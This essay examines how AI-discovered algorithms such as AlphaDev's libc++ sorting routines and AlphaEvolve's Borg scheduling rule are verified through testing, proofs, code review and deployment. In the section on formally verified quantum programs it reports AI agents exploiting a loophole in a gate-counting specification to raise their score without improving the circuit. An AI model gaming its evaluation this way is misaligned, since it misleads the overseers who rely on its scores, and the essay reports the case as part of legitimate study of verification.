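# Production adoption as verification of AI-discovered algorithms

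## How an AI-discovered algorithm comes into use, and what its use might prove

In April 2022 the maintainers of libc++, who decide which changes go into the LLVM compiler project's C++ standard library, accepted new routines for sorting three, four and five numbers. An AI system called AlphaDev had found the algorithms these routines use. A standard library holds ready-made code for common tasks, and libc++ has several million users, according to DeepMind's paper on AlphaDev, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023). By May 2024 Google had also begun using a rule from a second AI system, AlphaEvolve, in its data centres. For each computing job, the rule scores every machine that could take it, and the scheduling software, Borg, uses the scores to pick one.

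Engineers put both algorithms straight into production, the live systems that serve real users or workloads, before either had appeared in a journal. Such adoption can reasonably count as a kind of verification, since people who run bad code suffer the consequences. How much it verifies depends on what the engineers checked in the process and on which conclusion one wants to draw.

### Two ways of searching for an algorithm

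AlphaDev uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward. Mankowitz and colleagues turned the writing of a sorting routine into a single-player game. The player starts with an empty program, and each move adds one assembly instruction, a basic processor operation such as copying a value or comparing two. After every move, the game runs the program so far on test sequences and compares the results with the correctly sorted ones. The reward depends on correctness and on speed, which is either estimated from the program's length or measured on real machines. A neural network receives the current program and the contents of memory and the processor's registers, and guides a search through the possible next moves. The design extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for playing chess and Go. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) point out in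 *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that one wrong instruction can invalidate the whole routine, which is much of what makes the game hard.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeatedly modifies an existing program. An engineer supplies the program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an automated evaluator, a function that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and some other earlier attempts from a database and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A large language model proposes an edit, and the system applies it, evaluates the result, and stores the new program with its scores so that later prompts can include good programs. The system uses two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one that generates many candidates and a stronger one that occasionally contributes better ideas. Besides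 the Borg rule, it produced a heuristic (a rule that usually gives good results without guaranteeing the best) for splitting large matrix multiplications into blocks, which made an important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster on average.

In both systems, the search optimises only what the evaluator measures. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve therefore cannot handle problems that require manual experiments. People must also later assess any property missing from the score, such as how the code behaves on unusual data or whether someone unfamiliar with it could maintain it.

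### From search to production

The evaluator screens candidates first, and its results are more conclusive for some problems than for others. For the three-number sort, AlphaDev's tests cover every ordering of three elements, and a candidate either sorts them all or fails. For the Borg rule, Novikov and colleagues used a simulator of Google's data centres, with historical snapshots of workloads and capacity as input. Such a simulator estimates how well a rule would have done in the past, which is useful only to the extent that the future resembles the past. They therefore tested the winning rule again on recent data that the search had not used.

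Engineers then choose among the candidates, and they do not always take the top scorer. AlphaDev's shortest program for sorting five numbers has 42 instructions, but DeepMind based its contribution to the library on a 43-instruction version because it led to more efficient C++. Google preferred AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg to a scheduler trained by deep reinforcement learning, partly for its performance and partly because the rule is a few lines of ordinary code that engineers can read, debug and predict.

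Some discoveries need translation before anyone can maintain them. AlphaDev wrote instructions for x86 processors, the family that Intel and AMD make, while libc++ consists of C++ source code that a compiler turns into instructions for many kinds of chip. DeepMind's engineers translated the assembly programs into C++ that expressed the same ideas. The library's users therefore run instructions that a compiler generated from the engineers' version of what AlphaDev found. DeepMind also measured gains on ARM chips, for which AlphaDev had written no instructions. AlphaEvolve's discoveries need much less translation because it edits source code from the beginning.

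The next step is code review, in which other programmers read and question a proposed change before anyone merges it into the project's main code. LLVM's policy requires all developers to have significant changes reviewed. Gelmi (2022) submitted the AlphaDev routines on 24 January 2022 in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, noting that reinforcement learning had generated them. O'Dwyer (2022), commenting on the same patch, spotted needless copying in the code and asked for a test to guard against it. If a community member raises a serious concern about a recently merged change, LLVM expects its author to withdraw it promptly while the discussion continues.

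A benchmark is a program that times code on chosen inputs under controlled conditions. Benchmarking often overlaps with review instead of following it. Gelmi's submission, for example, already included timings for sorting lists of random integers on isolated machines with three kinds of processor. The reported gains reached 70% for sequences of five elements and shrank to about 1.7% for very long ones. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and compare, but someone has to choose the inputs, and people sort many kinds of data besides random integers.

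A staged release tests a change on live systems. Engineers apply the change to a small share of machines or users for a limited time, compare them with the rest, and then either widen the release or carry out a rollback, which withdraws a change already in production. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance for engineers who run large services, treats the partial deployment and its evaluation as one procedure that informs the decision to continue. There is no detailed public record of whether the Borg rule went through this procedure. Novikov and colleagues report the simulator result and then a rollout across the entire fleet, without describing any stage in between. Software libraries have no close equivalent, because users upgrade on their own schedules and nobody can monitor them all or withdraw the change from every machine.

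Monitoring continues after release. For the Borg rule, measurements across the fleet agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Monitoring a library mostly relies on users reporting bugs.

This path is becoming common. AlphaEvolve had become a core component of Google's infrastructure by May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), and in July Google opened it to all its cloud customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists four steps for those customers: define the problem, measure candidates with a scoring function, optimise, and apply the result directly to production workloads. Human review is not a separate step, but the software company JetBrains, an early customer, says in a comment on the same page that "Engineers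 still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

### Adoption before publication

Scientific results normally gain acceptance through peer review and replication rather than through use in production. A journal editor sends the manuscript to referees, who judge from the text whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the result is new enough to publish, but seldom run the code. Another group may later repeat the work.

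The maintainers of a software project judge contributions by different criteria. LLVM's policy lists the aims of code review as readable and maintainable code, fewer defects, good use of contributors' experience, and the training of new contributors. Since novelty is not one of these aims, a maintainer can accept code even if the idea behind it is old. A maintainer can also reject a brilliant idea because nobody will be able to maintain it.

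In the AlphaDev case, adoption came before publication, which is unusual. LLVM's *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (2022), the record of the merge, is dated 8 April 2022, and *Nature* published the paper fourteen months later, on 7 June 2023. The maintainers therefore could not have relied on the journal's assessment. The paper's abstract, however, presents the routines' inclusion in the library as one of the results, so treating the merge and the publication as two independent confirmations counts some of the evidence twice. The gap was about as long for the Borg rule. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of 14 May 2025, describes the rule as having already been in production for over a year, and the accompanying technical account was the company's own white paper.

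Replication also tests whether a search method can find a result again, while adoption tests only the result. *FunSearch*, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, became known for constructing large cap sets, collections of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that only 4 of 140 independent runs found the headline result. That low success rate doesn't make the cap set any less valid, and anyone can check it point by point. Engineers who adopt an algorithm likewise need it to work, but don't need the search to find it again. Years of successful use would therefore be very little evidence of how reliable the search method is.

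### Six claims

An algorithm's use in production can support at least six different claims, and people who cite it often do not say which one they mean.

1. The output is correct. The routine puts every possible input in order, or the placement rule never sends a job to a machine that cannot run it.
2. It is faster or cheaper where it runs. This is always a comparison with a baseline, either the earlier algorithm or an estimate of what would have happened without the change, and it holds for particular machines under a particular load.
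3. The AI's idea caused the gain. A patch can carry other improvements along with the discovery. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the faster sorting both to a new sequence of instructions that AlphaDev found and to branchless code, which avoids jumps that the processor might guess wrongly. Human-designed sorting routines already used branchless code.
4. It would help elsewhere. Novikov and colleagues describe the Borg rule as tailored to Google's own workloads and capacity, so another company with a different mix of jobs might gain less from it, or nothing.
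5. It is new, or the best possible. These are separate matters, and each needs its own evidence: a search of earlier work for novelty, a proof for optimality. DeepMind did prove that no program in its instruction set sorts three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions. That took an enumeration of roughly 10<sup>32</sup> programs and more than three days, and the method is already infeasible for four numbers.
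6. It has no harmful side effects. A change that speeds up one operation may slow down another, use more memory, or leave behind code that the next engineer cannot safely alter.

Adoption is better evidence for some of these claims than for others, and much of the difference depends on who is harmed by a mistake. Claims 1, 2 and 6 concern the adopter's own systems, so the adopter has a reason to check them before release and to keep looking afterwards. An engineer who merges a sort that loses an element, for example, will get bug reports. This reason is weaker when failures are harder to notice. A crash gets attention within hours, while a slight slowdown on a rare kind of data could go unnoticed for years.

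An adopter loses almost nothing by being wrong about claims 3, 4 and 5. A routine saves the same amount of time whether the speedup comes from the AI's idea or from the C++ around it, and whether or not somebody published the trick decades ago. For example, AlphaEvolve proposed a rewrite of an arithmetic circuit that removed unnecessary bits. Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and the change went into the plans for an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues report that the software that turns such plans into a physical layout had independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would presumably have had the saving anyway.

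## Correctness checks made before deployment

Of the six claims, the claim that the output is correct depends least on deployment. In each of the main cases, DeepMind or Google had reasons to trust the algorithm's results before any user relied on them, though some of these reasons were much stronger than others.

### Testing every ordering

Three 32-bit integers can take about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> combinations of values, too many to test, but a sorting routine that only compares the numbers and moves them around can be checked with far fewer tests. Such a routine takes the same steps for 10, 30, 20 as for 1, 3, 2, because every comparison has the same result. One test therefore covers all inputs that share an ordering. Three different numbers have 6 orderings, four have 24 and five have 120.

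These counts leave out ties. Three elements have six more patterns in which two are equal and the third is larger or smaller, and one in which all three are equal, for a total of 13. Four elements have 75 patterns and five have 541. A computer can test all of them in a fraction of a second.

A sorting routine can pass every test on different numbers and still fail when some are equal. Suppose it puts a value in the first slot if none of the other values are smaller, the second if one is, and the third if two are. This sorts all six orderings of three different numbers. But given 5, 5 and 8, it writes both fives to the first slot and nothing to the second.

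Mankowitz and colleagues report that the test inputs for the three-element search "comprise all sequences of unsorted elements of length 3", but it is unclear from this wording whether they included ties. For the finished programs, DeepMind published its assembly code for sorting three to eight elements, along with tests that the paper describes as exhaustive. Exhaustive testing is still practical at eight elements, which have 40,320 orderings without ties and 545,835 with them. Anyone can rerun the published tests instead of relying on DeepMind's report.

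The counting argument assumes that comparisons are consistent, so that if one value is less than a second and the second is less than a third, the first is less than the third. Integers always satisfy this. Floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals, include a "not a number" value that is neither less than, equal to, nor greater than anything, so a list containing it matches none of the 541 patterns. In C++, the caller is responsible for supplying data and comparisons that the sort can handle, and a mistake may surface only after release.

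A test result also holds only for the program that was tested. The exhaustive tests accompany the assembly code, but libc++ users run a compiled C++ translation. Like the assembly code, the translation only compares and moves values, so the same short list of orderings would be enough to check it. But someone has to test the translation on that list, and strictly speaking, test each compiler's output.

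### The swap move

Testing can show that a routine works without explaining why. The AlphaDev discovery that went into libc++, which Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move, also has a short proof.

The standard method for sorting a few numbers is a sorting network, a fixed sequence of steps that each put one pair of values in order. Call the three values A, B and C. The network first orders B and C, so that B is at most C. Its two remaining steps then have this combined effect:

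- the first output is min(A, B, C), the smallest of the three;
- the second output is max(min(A, C), B);
- the third output is max(A, C).

AlphaDev's program computes the first output as min(A, B) instead of min(A, B, C), which saves one instruction. The two formulas always give the same result because the first step has already ensured that B is at most C, so C can never be smaller than both A and B.

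For example, suppose the input is 5, 8, 2. The first step swaps the last two values, giving A = 5, B = 2 and C = 8. The table shows this case and the cases where A is smaller or larger than both B and C.

| A | B | C | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 | max(1, 2) = 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | max(5, 2) = 5 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | max(8, 2) = 8 | 9 |

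Without the first step, the shortcut can lose a value. Applied directly to 5, 8, 2, it gives min(5, 8) = 5, then max(2, 8) = 8, then max(5, 2) = 5. The output is 5, 8, 5, which omits the 2 and repeats the 5. The older formula would have returned 2, 8, 5, which is out of order but contains the right numbers. Anyone who reuses the swap move elsewhere therefore has to check that something earlier guarantees B ≤ C.

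AlphaDev's other trick, the copy move, relies on the same kind of guarantee. In a network for eight elements, earlier steps ensure that D is at least min(A, C), so the program can replace min(A, C, D) with min(A, C). The libc++ patch covers only three to five elements, so it did not need the copy move.

The proof covers only the formulas. A program can implement a correct formula wrongly, for instance by reading a value from the wrong register, but exhaustive tests would catch that. The small sorts have both a proof and exhaustive tests, so their correctness is about as secure as that of any code in everyday use.

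### Correct by construction

Google relied on limiting what AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule could affect, because it could not check the rule against a list of correct placements. Unlike a sorting routine, which has one right answer for each input, a job scheduler usually has many acceptable answers.

Borg works out which machines are available and able to run a job before the rule scores them, so the job goes to a machine that can run it whatever the scores. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". The argument does not depend on how good the AI's search was, and it would also apply to any replacement for the rule.

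The correctness argument rules out invalid placements but not poor ones, so it would also apply to a rule that scored machines at random. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 4 GB of memory. One machine has exactly that much free, and another has 4 cores and 32 GB free. Both placements are valid, but the second leaves 28 GB of memory stranded, because no further job can run there without a free core. Google therefore had to estimate the rule's quality separately, in the simulator and then across the fleet.

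"Effectively" is a sensible qualification because the argument depends on Borg's own filter working and the rule always returning a usable score. The published formula divides by the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, so it gives no sensible score for a job that requests none. Borg may never receive such a job, or the surrounding code may handle it, but the ranking argument itself doesn't protect against this case.

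Novikov and colleagues make a similar argument for the matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a small, heavily used program that runs one operation on an AI chip. AlphaEvolve changed the tiling heuristic, which determines how the kernel splits its work into blocks, but not the mathematical operation. Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum of many smaller products, and the choice of blocks affects only how the kernel groups them, so the heuristic cannot drop a term or substitute a different formula.

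Computers round as they add, so the way numbers are grouped can change their sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them one at a time, each step gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, so the final answer is 100. If it adds them in pairs, it gets 100 and 0.8, and their sum rounds to 101. The true total is 101.2. Neither answer is a bug, and neural-network training normally tolerates rounding differences much smaller than these. Two training runs with different tilings may not match digit for digit, so "correct" here means correct up to rounding.

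Compiler faults are a more serious gap. A new block size can lead the compiler to generate machine code that nobody has run before, and if the compiler handles that size incorrectly, the results will be wrong even though the heuristic is not at fault. Google timed the candidates on real chips, using matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users. This would probably have exposed crashes on those shapes, but detecting wrong results would require a separate comparison of outputs.

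In both cases, Google's engineers guaranteed correctness by letting AlphaEvolve edit only code that could affect the preference among valid placements or the speed of the multiplication. If they had also let it edit Borg's filter or the multiplication itself, the search could have produced invalid placements or wrong multiplication results.

### Sample inputs and expert judgement

Engineers often cannot test every input or confine a change to harmless code, so they have to test a sample of inputs, ask experts to examine the code, or both. The same two DeepMind papers contain several examples, but the evidence in these cases is weaker or less clearly documented.

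AlphaDev also produced a routine for decoding VarInts, the variable-length whole numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending structured data. Each byte of a VarInt holds seven bits of the number and one bit that signals whether another byte follows, so the number 300 takes two bytes and the largest 64-bit numbers take ten. Mankowitz and colleagues rewarded AlphaDev for correctly decoding 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses of the format.

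There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible 64-bit values, and the shortcut that worked for sorting can't be used here because a decoder calculates with individual bits, so success on one number does not guarantee success on others. If none of the 80 inputs had ten bytes, for example, a routine that mishandled the tenth byte would pass. The routine could also mishandle malformed data, such as a message that ends just after signalling that another byte will follow. Eighty examples are enough to guide a search but would be weak evidence for releasing a decoder that strangers can send data to. The routine was roughly three times as fast as the human benchmark, but the paper presents it as a demonstration that AlphaDev works beyond sorting, not as code in production.

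AlphaEvolve's work on FlashAttention had stronger support. FlashAttention is a widely used implementation of attention, the central computation in the transformer networks behind most language models. AlphaEvolve edited its compiler-generated intermediate code, in a configuration that serves a large model on graphics processors. This code was meant for debugging, not for people to edit, and a bad edit could easily have changed the results. For every proposed edit, Google ran the old and new versions on random inputs and compared their outputs. According to Novikov and colleagues, human experts then "rigorously confirmed" that the final version was correct for all inputs.

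Random tests find common errors but often miss rare ones. If a fault affects one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 99% chance of missing it. Other faults may occur only on inputs outside the range the tests sample. Attention, for example, raises the number *e* to the power of each score, and the result exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number once a score passes about 88. Standard code avoids this by first subtracting the largest score from every score. A version without the subtraction would be shorter and would match the standard code on moderate inputs but fail on large ones.

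The experts' confirmation addresses such cases, so most of the confidence in the final code depends on it. Novikov and colleagues do not describe how the experts reached their conclusion. The experts could have used a formal equivalence proof or a careful reading by two engineers, which would deserve different amounts of trust. The white paper gives a 32% speedup for the main kernel but does not report a rollout.

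The circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified for Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, is a similar case with higher stakes, because Google cannot fix a fault in a chip it has already manufactured. The rewrite was meant to reduce the area and power use of the circuit, which is part of the chip's matrix multiplication unit. Google required the proposal to pass "robust verification methods", but the white paper does not name them. Chip designers have tools that can prove two circuits equivalent, so this check may well have been stronger than any that Google made for FlashAttention.

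Google's synthesis tools independently removed the same bits. These tools are supposed to simplify a circuit without altering what it computes, so this is further evidence that the bits were unnecessary and the change was correct.

### Machine-checked proof

Some algorithms can be shown to be correct before anyone uses them. One example is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The method amounts to an algebraic identity with 4,096 coefficients, and if every coefficient matches, the method works for all 4 × 4 matrices. Novikov and colleagues rounded the numbers in each candidate to integers or half-integers so that the check would be exact, with no numerical error.

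For more complicated claims, researchers can use a proof assistant such as Lean. They write the claim and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel (unrelated to the kernels on AI chips) checks every step. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Fourier transform, the operation that splits a signal into its frequencies. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that, in the standard model, which counts weighted sums of two values, a transform of *n* samples needs about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations and can be done with about that many. The usual fast method takes about *n* log *n*.

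Within a day, a blogger had rebuilt the Lean proof on a personal computer, which took about four hours. The rebuild contained no unfinished proofs or added assumptions, and Lean rejected a version of the theorem that the blogger had deliberately altered. Production use could not have provided this kind of assurance, because deployment tests one algorithm at a time and the lower bound covers every possible circuit in the model.

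The proof is much less informative about practical speed. The proof's model of computation leaves out the time spent moving data and reading memory, which makes up most of the running time of real Fourier transform software, and OpenAI's paper contains no implementation. Maier calculates that for a million samples, even a perfect implementation could save at most a factor of four to five, before accounting for constants that could wipe out the gain.

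Google's quantum algorithms of the same month could not have gone into production, because the computers they need do not exist yet. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg et al., 2026) describes teams of AI agents that wrote quantum programs along with Lean proofs of their correctness and resource use. One program computes the arcsine function with less than 1/290 of the resources of the best published version. For that problem, the agents started with a restricted type of circuit that ordinary computers can simulate, which let them check candidates in seconds. They then dropped the restriction, relied on proofs to check correctness, and cut resource use by another 11%.

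Such a proof is only as useful as the specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. An external verifier compared every submission with a frozen copy of the specification so that agents could not make the task easier by editing it. Some agents still found loopholes in the specification. One was in how it counted a certain type of quantum gate, and exploiting it improved the official score without improving the circuit. Researchers and agent teams had to revise the specifications to close these loopholes. According to Shirobokov and colleagues, people now need to review only the specification, which is far shorter than the proofs but still takes expertise to get right.

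Formal proofs in pure mathematics also need to be checked against the original problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the 372 problems in OpenAI's early October release. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Maier did compare the formal statements for the Fourier transform with its paper, and found that they match.

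A specification can easily be incomplete. If a sorting specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a routine that always returns 1, 2, 3 satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain exactly the input values. A proof assistant could then easily certify a small sort against both conditions, although exhaustive testing already provides nearly the same assurance.

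The Borg rule is harder to verify before deployment. A proof could show that Borg's filter sends every job to a machine able to run it. But the rule's more valuable property is that it wastes less capacity on the jobs Google's users will submit, and nobody can prove that in advance because those jobs aren't yet known.

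## Code review by maintainers

AlphaDev's sorting routines also had to satisfy LLVM reviewers who had not helped make them. The full discussion of the patch, D118029, is in LLVM's archive, so anyone can see what the reviewers asked for and what they did not discuss.

### The code that reviewers saw

Gelmi, a DeepMind engineer who later co-authored the AlphaDev paper, at first changed only the file that contains `std::sort`, the library's general sorting function. The commit message, the permanent note that accompanies the merged change, repeats the description's statement that the routines "have been generated using Reinforcement Learning". Neither names AlphaDev, explains the search or includes any assembly code.

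The reviewers read only the C++ translation by Mankowitz and colleagues. Its five-element version came from the 43-instruction program. No reviewer examined the 42-instruction program, so the merge provides no evidence about it.

The translated code still uses AlphaDev's main idea. LLVM's source code implements it in two small functions. One compares two values and exchanges them if they are out of order. The other performs the swap move, which takes two comparisons. According to a comment above that function, the last two of its three values must already be in order.

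The merged three-element routine calls each function once, and the merged five-element routine calls each three times. The merged four-element routine calls the first function five times and never calls the second, so it is an ordinary sorting network that uses only what human programmers already had. This fits DeepMind's own result for four elements, in which AlphaDev matched the best human program at 28 instructions but didn't beat it.

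### Seventy-four days of review

Libc++ developers Nikolas Klauser, Arthur O'Dwyer and Louis Dionne did most of the reviewing. None of them co-wrote the AlphaDev paper. Gelmi also requested a review from Minjae Hwang, who did co-write it, but the merge record lists only Dionne, Klauser and the libc++ group as reviewers.

Klauser responded within 22 minutes of the submission on 24 January 2022 and blocked the patch over style and naming. One function was called `__magic_swap`, which Klauser considered "a really bad name". Two days later, Klauser asked why the four-element benchmarks looked poor and whether the routines could handle more types of data, and said the logic still needed a closer look. O'Dwyer had only glanced at the code by then.

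By 2 February, Klauser had checked the sorting logic and reported in one sentence that it looked good. The thread contains no other explicit report of such a check. Klauser accepted the patch that day but wanted Dionne to look at it too. Most of the remaining discussion was about when the library should use the new routines, and the answer changed twice:

| Date in 2022 | Values the routines would sort | Ways of comparing them |
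|---|---|---|
| 24 January | integers | any |
| 1 February | integers and floating-point numbers | any |
| 30 March | integers and floating-point numbers | standard "less than" or "greater than" only |

Gelmi made the first change after Klauser noticed that floating-point numbers should benefit as well. Klauser then suggested including small compound types, such as an integer that may be absent. They dropped the idea after Gelmi tried it and found that, on an ARM processor, sorting four such values became 14% slower and sorting five became 13.5% slower, probably because the compiler no longer produced branchless code.

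The second change came from a more serious objection. A program that calls `std::sort` can supply its own comparator, a rule that decides which of two elements comes first. The comparator may be slow. To sort a list of customer numbers by customer name, for example, it has to look up two names for each comparison. O'Dwyer asked on 24 February whether the patch would slow such programs down. Gelmi was "pretty certain" that it would, because the branchless routines call the comparator more often on average.

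The new five-element sorting routine always makes nine comparisons. The old one stops early when it can, and averages about 7.7 for five different values in random order. The extra comparisons take less time than the mispredicted branches they replace if each comparison is a single processor instruction, but if each one requires two lookups, making 17% more of them adds significant time.

At that point the patch chose its routine based only on the data type, so a list of integers with an expensive comparator would have got the slower code. Dionne explained the problem in late March and suggested using the new routines only with simple comparators. Gelmi made that change on 30 March. DeepMind's benchmarks for the patch had sorted random integers in the usual way, so they could not have exposed the slowdown, which the reviewers found by thinking about how other people use the library.

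The reviewers also found gaps in the library's own tests. An existing test should have caught the needless copying of the comparator that O'Dwyer spotted. But the test sorted pointers, and the library did not use the new routines for pointers, so the test had passed without running them. Gelmi added a version of the test that sorts integers.

Dionne's comments in March led Gelmi to make a more important addition, a check that the output of `std::sort` contains the same values as the input. The existing tests checked only that the output was in order, so a routine that lost a value, as the swap move can when its assumption doesn't hold, could have passed. Gelmi also added tests for other container and element types. The patch grew from one file to four: the sorting code, its benchmarks and two sets of tests.

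In February, O'Dwyer proposed delaying the patch until the project had written `ranges::sort`, a newer form of the function that would require changes to the same code. O'Dwyer was also uneasy about how much the patch changed an existing test. Klauser replied that work on `ranges::sort` would probably not begin for four to six months, and the review continued.

Dionne accepted the patch on 6 April, calling it "a no-brainer since we've made this more conservative". The remaining requests were about test style. Gelmi did not have permission to merge changes, so Klauser merged the patch on 8 April. Nobody updated the description, and the commit message still describes the routines as being for integers and reports benchmarks for integers only. It does not mention that the code also sorts floating-point numbers, or that it runs only with simple comparators.

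### The merged code since 2022

Before AlphaDev, nobody had changed these routines for more than a decade, according to Mankowitz and colleagues. The code around them then changed a great deal. The small sorts are one part of `std::sort`, which first splits a long list repeatedly into smaller and larger values, a step called partitioning. In *Modify std::sort*, nilayvaish (2022) proposed a faster partitioning method for numbers on the same day that Gelmi narrowed the AlphaDev patch. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022), published twelve days after the merge, describes the wider effort to replace the library's sorting algorithm.

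The new partitioning method came to use AlphaDev's condition for simple comparators. Gelmi had written the condition to recognise comparators passed by reference (a C++ way of handing over an object without copying it), because `std::sort` passed them that way. In February 2023, another change to the library began testing the condition with comparators in their plain form, so the condition was never true at that point in the code and the library stopped using the fast partitioning. Kutenin (2024), in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*, traced the fault more than a year and a half later. The library had fallen back on a slower method that also sorts correctly, so correctness tests would not have revealed the fault. Kutenin mentions only the partitioning step, not AlphaDev's small sorts.

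A clean-up exposed the fault. During the 2022 review, Dionne had objected to the extra layer of functions that chose between the old and new routines. Gelmi kept the layer because the old routines also returned a count of swaps and the new ones did not. In February 2023, Klauser found that nothing used the count for four and five elements and removed it, as LLVM's change log records. In August 2024, Klauser (2024) also removed the layer and rewrote the condition for simple comparators. Dionne approved the change after a live review, describing it as a reorganisation "without meaningful functionality change".

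Three weeks after the merge, Di Bella (2024) reported that sorting collections of up to about 300 elements had become roughly 20% slower. Kornienko (2024) put the slowdown at 5% to 25%, depending on the platform. Sorting lists of more than 5,000 elements had become 1.3 to 2 times as fast, but Kornienko's production systems sorted shorter ones. Dionne (2024) suggested withdrawing the change and splitting it up, and the project then rolled it back on 20 September.

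Kutenin then explained that the clean-up had accidentally switched the fast partitioning back on. The library's developers had always wanted it on, but it slowed down short lists of floating-point numbers. Klauser restored the clean-up on 30 October because it was an improvement overall.

Both episodes show that reading code is a weak test of its speed, though neither counts against AlphaDev's algorithms. Klauser and Dionne had both reviewed the AlphaDev patch closely and knew this file as well as anyone, yet neither foresaw that the clean-up would change running times by up to a factor of two. Engineers at Google discovered the change by measuring running times.

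Maintainers have reorganised the code around the AlphaDev routines several times without replacing them. LLVM's code of January 2025 still contains all three, with the same sequence of comparisons and exchanges, though the three-element routine now also returns whether it moved anything. A search index's August 2026 copy of LLVM's online source still has the three-element routine in that form.

### What reviewers usually find

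The AlphaDev review was slow and thorough, but its results were fairly typical. Two studies that predate AI coding tools describe what happens in ordinary reviews.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*. They observed and interviewed 17 developers, classified 570 review comments by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the most common reason people gave for reviewing code. But only about 14% of the comments concerned defects, mostly small and local ones, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer names or simpler structure. Reviewers struggled most to understand the change and the reasons for it, which they needed to do to find deeper defects.

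*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) combined interviews with 12 Google employees, a survey with 44 responses and the records of nine million reviewed changes. Review at Google was light and fast. The median change altered 24 lines, more than three-quarters of changes had one reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. Google introduced review to make sure that other people could understand the code.

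By these standards, AlphaDev's patch got exceptional attention, with three reviewers over 74 days. The mix of comments was still much like Microsoft's. Most were about names, style, C++ technicalities and tests. The reviewers found one real performance problem and one minor inefficiency, but no input that the routines sorted wrongly. Such an input probably didn't exist, because the routines were small and had been well tested beforehand.

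Neither study measured how many defects reviewers miss, which would require knowing all the defects in the code. If only a small share of review comments are about defects, reviewers may be overlooking them, or authors may have removed most of them before submission. So a figure such as 14% is not enough to work out how likely code is to be correct once it has passed review.

### What a maintainer's approval supports

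Maintainers are good judges of side effects. Klauser, O'Dwyer and Dionne had no stake in AlphaDev's reputation, but they would have had to deal with complaints if `std::sort` had become slower for programs with expensive comparators. Klauser ended up maintaining the code for years. They could also refuse the patch. Klauser and Dionne both blocked it at some point, and Dionne approved it only after Gelmi had narrowed it. A merge under these conditions is good evidence that the change would do little harm to the library or its users, as far as experienced people could foresee.

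The review is weaker evidence of correctness. One reviewer checked the logic but didn't explain how in the thread, and the added tests probably contributed more. Some unusual inputs never came up. For example, nobody mentioned the "not a number" value when Gelmi extended the routines to floating-point numbers.

The merged routines happen to handle values that are not numbers (NaNs) reasonably well, in that they never drop or duplicate anything. The swap move loses a value only if the third value is smaller than the second, and the earlier steps rule that out even when one of the two is NaN. This doesn't show that the review was reliable, since a version that did lose values could have passed the same discussion.

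The reviewers also did not need to find out why the new code was faster. Dionne summarised the patch as making the compiler use conditional moves instead of jumps, "and that's basically where the improvements come from". In the replies, Gelmi did not dispute this or mention the swap move, which the AlphaDev paper later named as a second cause. Nobody asked for a test that would separate the effects of the two. This made no difference to the library, but it means the merge is not evidence that the gain came from AlphaDev's discovery rather than from branchless code in general.

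The reviewers also did not ask whether anyone had published the swap move before or whether a shorter program might exist. They accepted the four-element routine on the same terms as the other two, even though AlphaDev had only matched existing work on that routine.

The review showed that the gain would not carry over to every setting, since the routines were a poor choice for some compound types and for expensive comparators. Klauser pointed out that the library cannot force the compiler to produce branchless code, and at Dionne's suggestion the function names were given the ending `maybe_branchless`. The maintainers accepted a speedup that depends on the code the compiler generates, which could change with any new compiler version.

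### AI-written patches and maintainers' time

AI systems now write far more patches than anyone could review with the care given to D118029. Many of these patches pass automated tests, so it matters how much a maintainer's judgement adds to a test result.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source projects, and it counts an AI's patch as successful if the patch passes the project's tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked active maintainers of three of these projects to review patches by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests. They also rejected some human patches that the projects had merged, and METR's estimate adjusts for this inconsistency.

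The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments, and METR warns against reading the result as a fixed limit on what they can do. The AlphaDev patch would have failed under the same conditions. Klauser blocked its first version within half an hour, and the patch became acceptable because Gelmi spent ten weeks answering questions, running extra benchmarks and adding tests.

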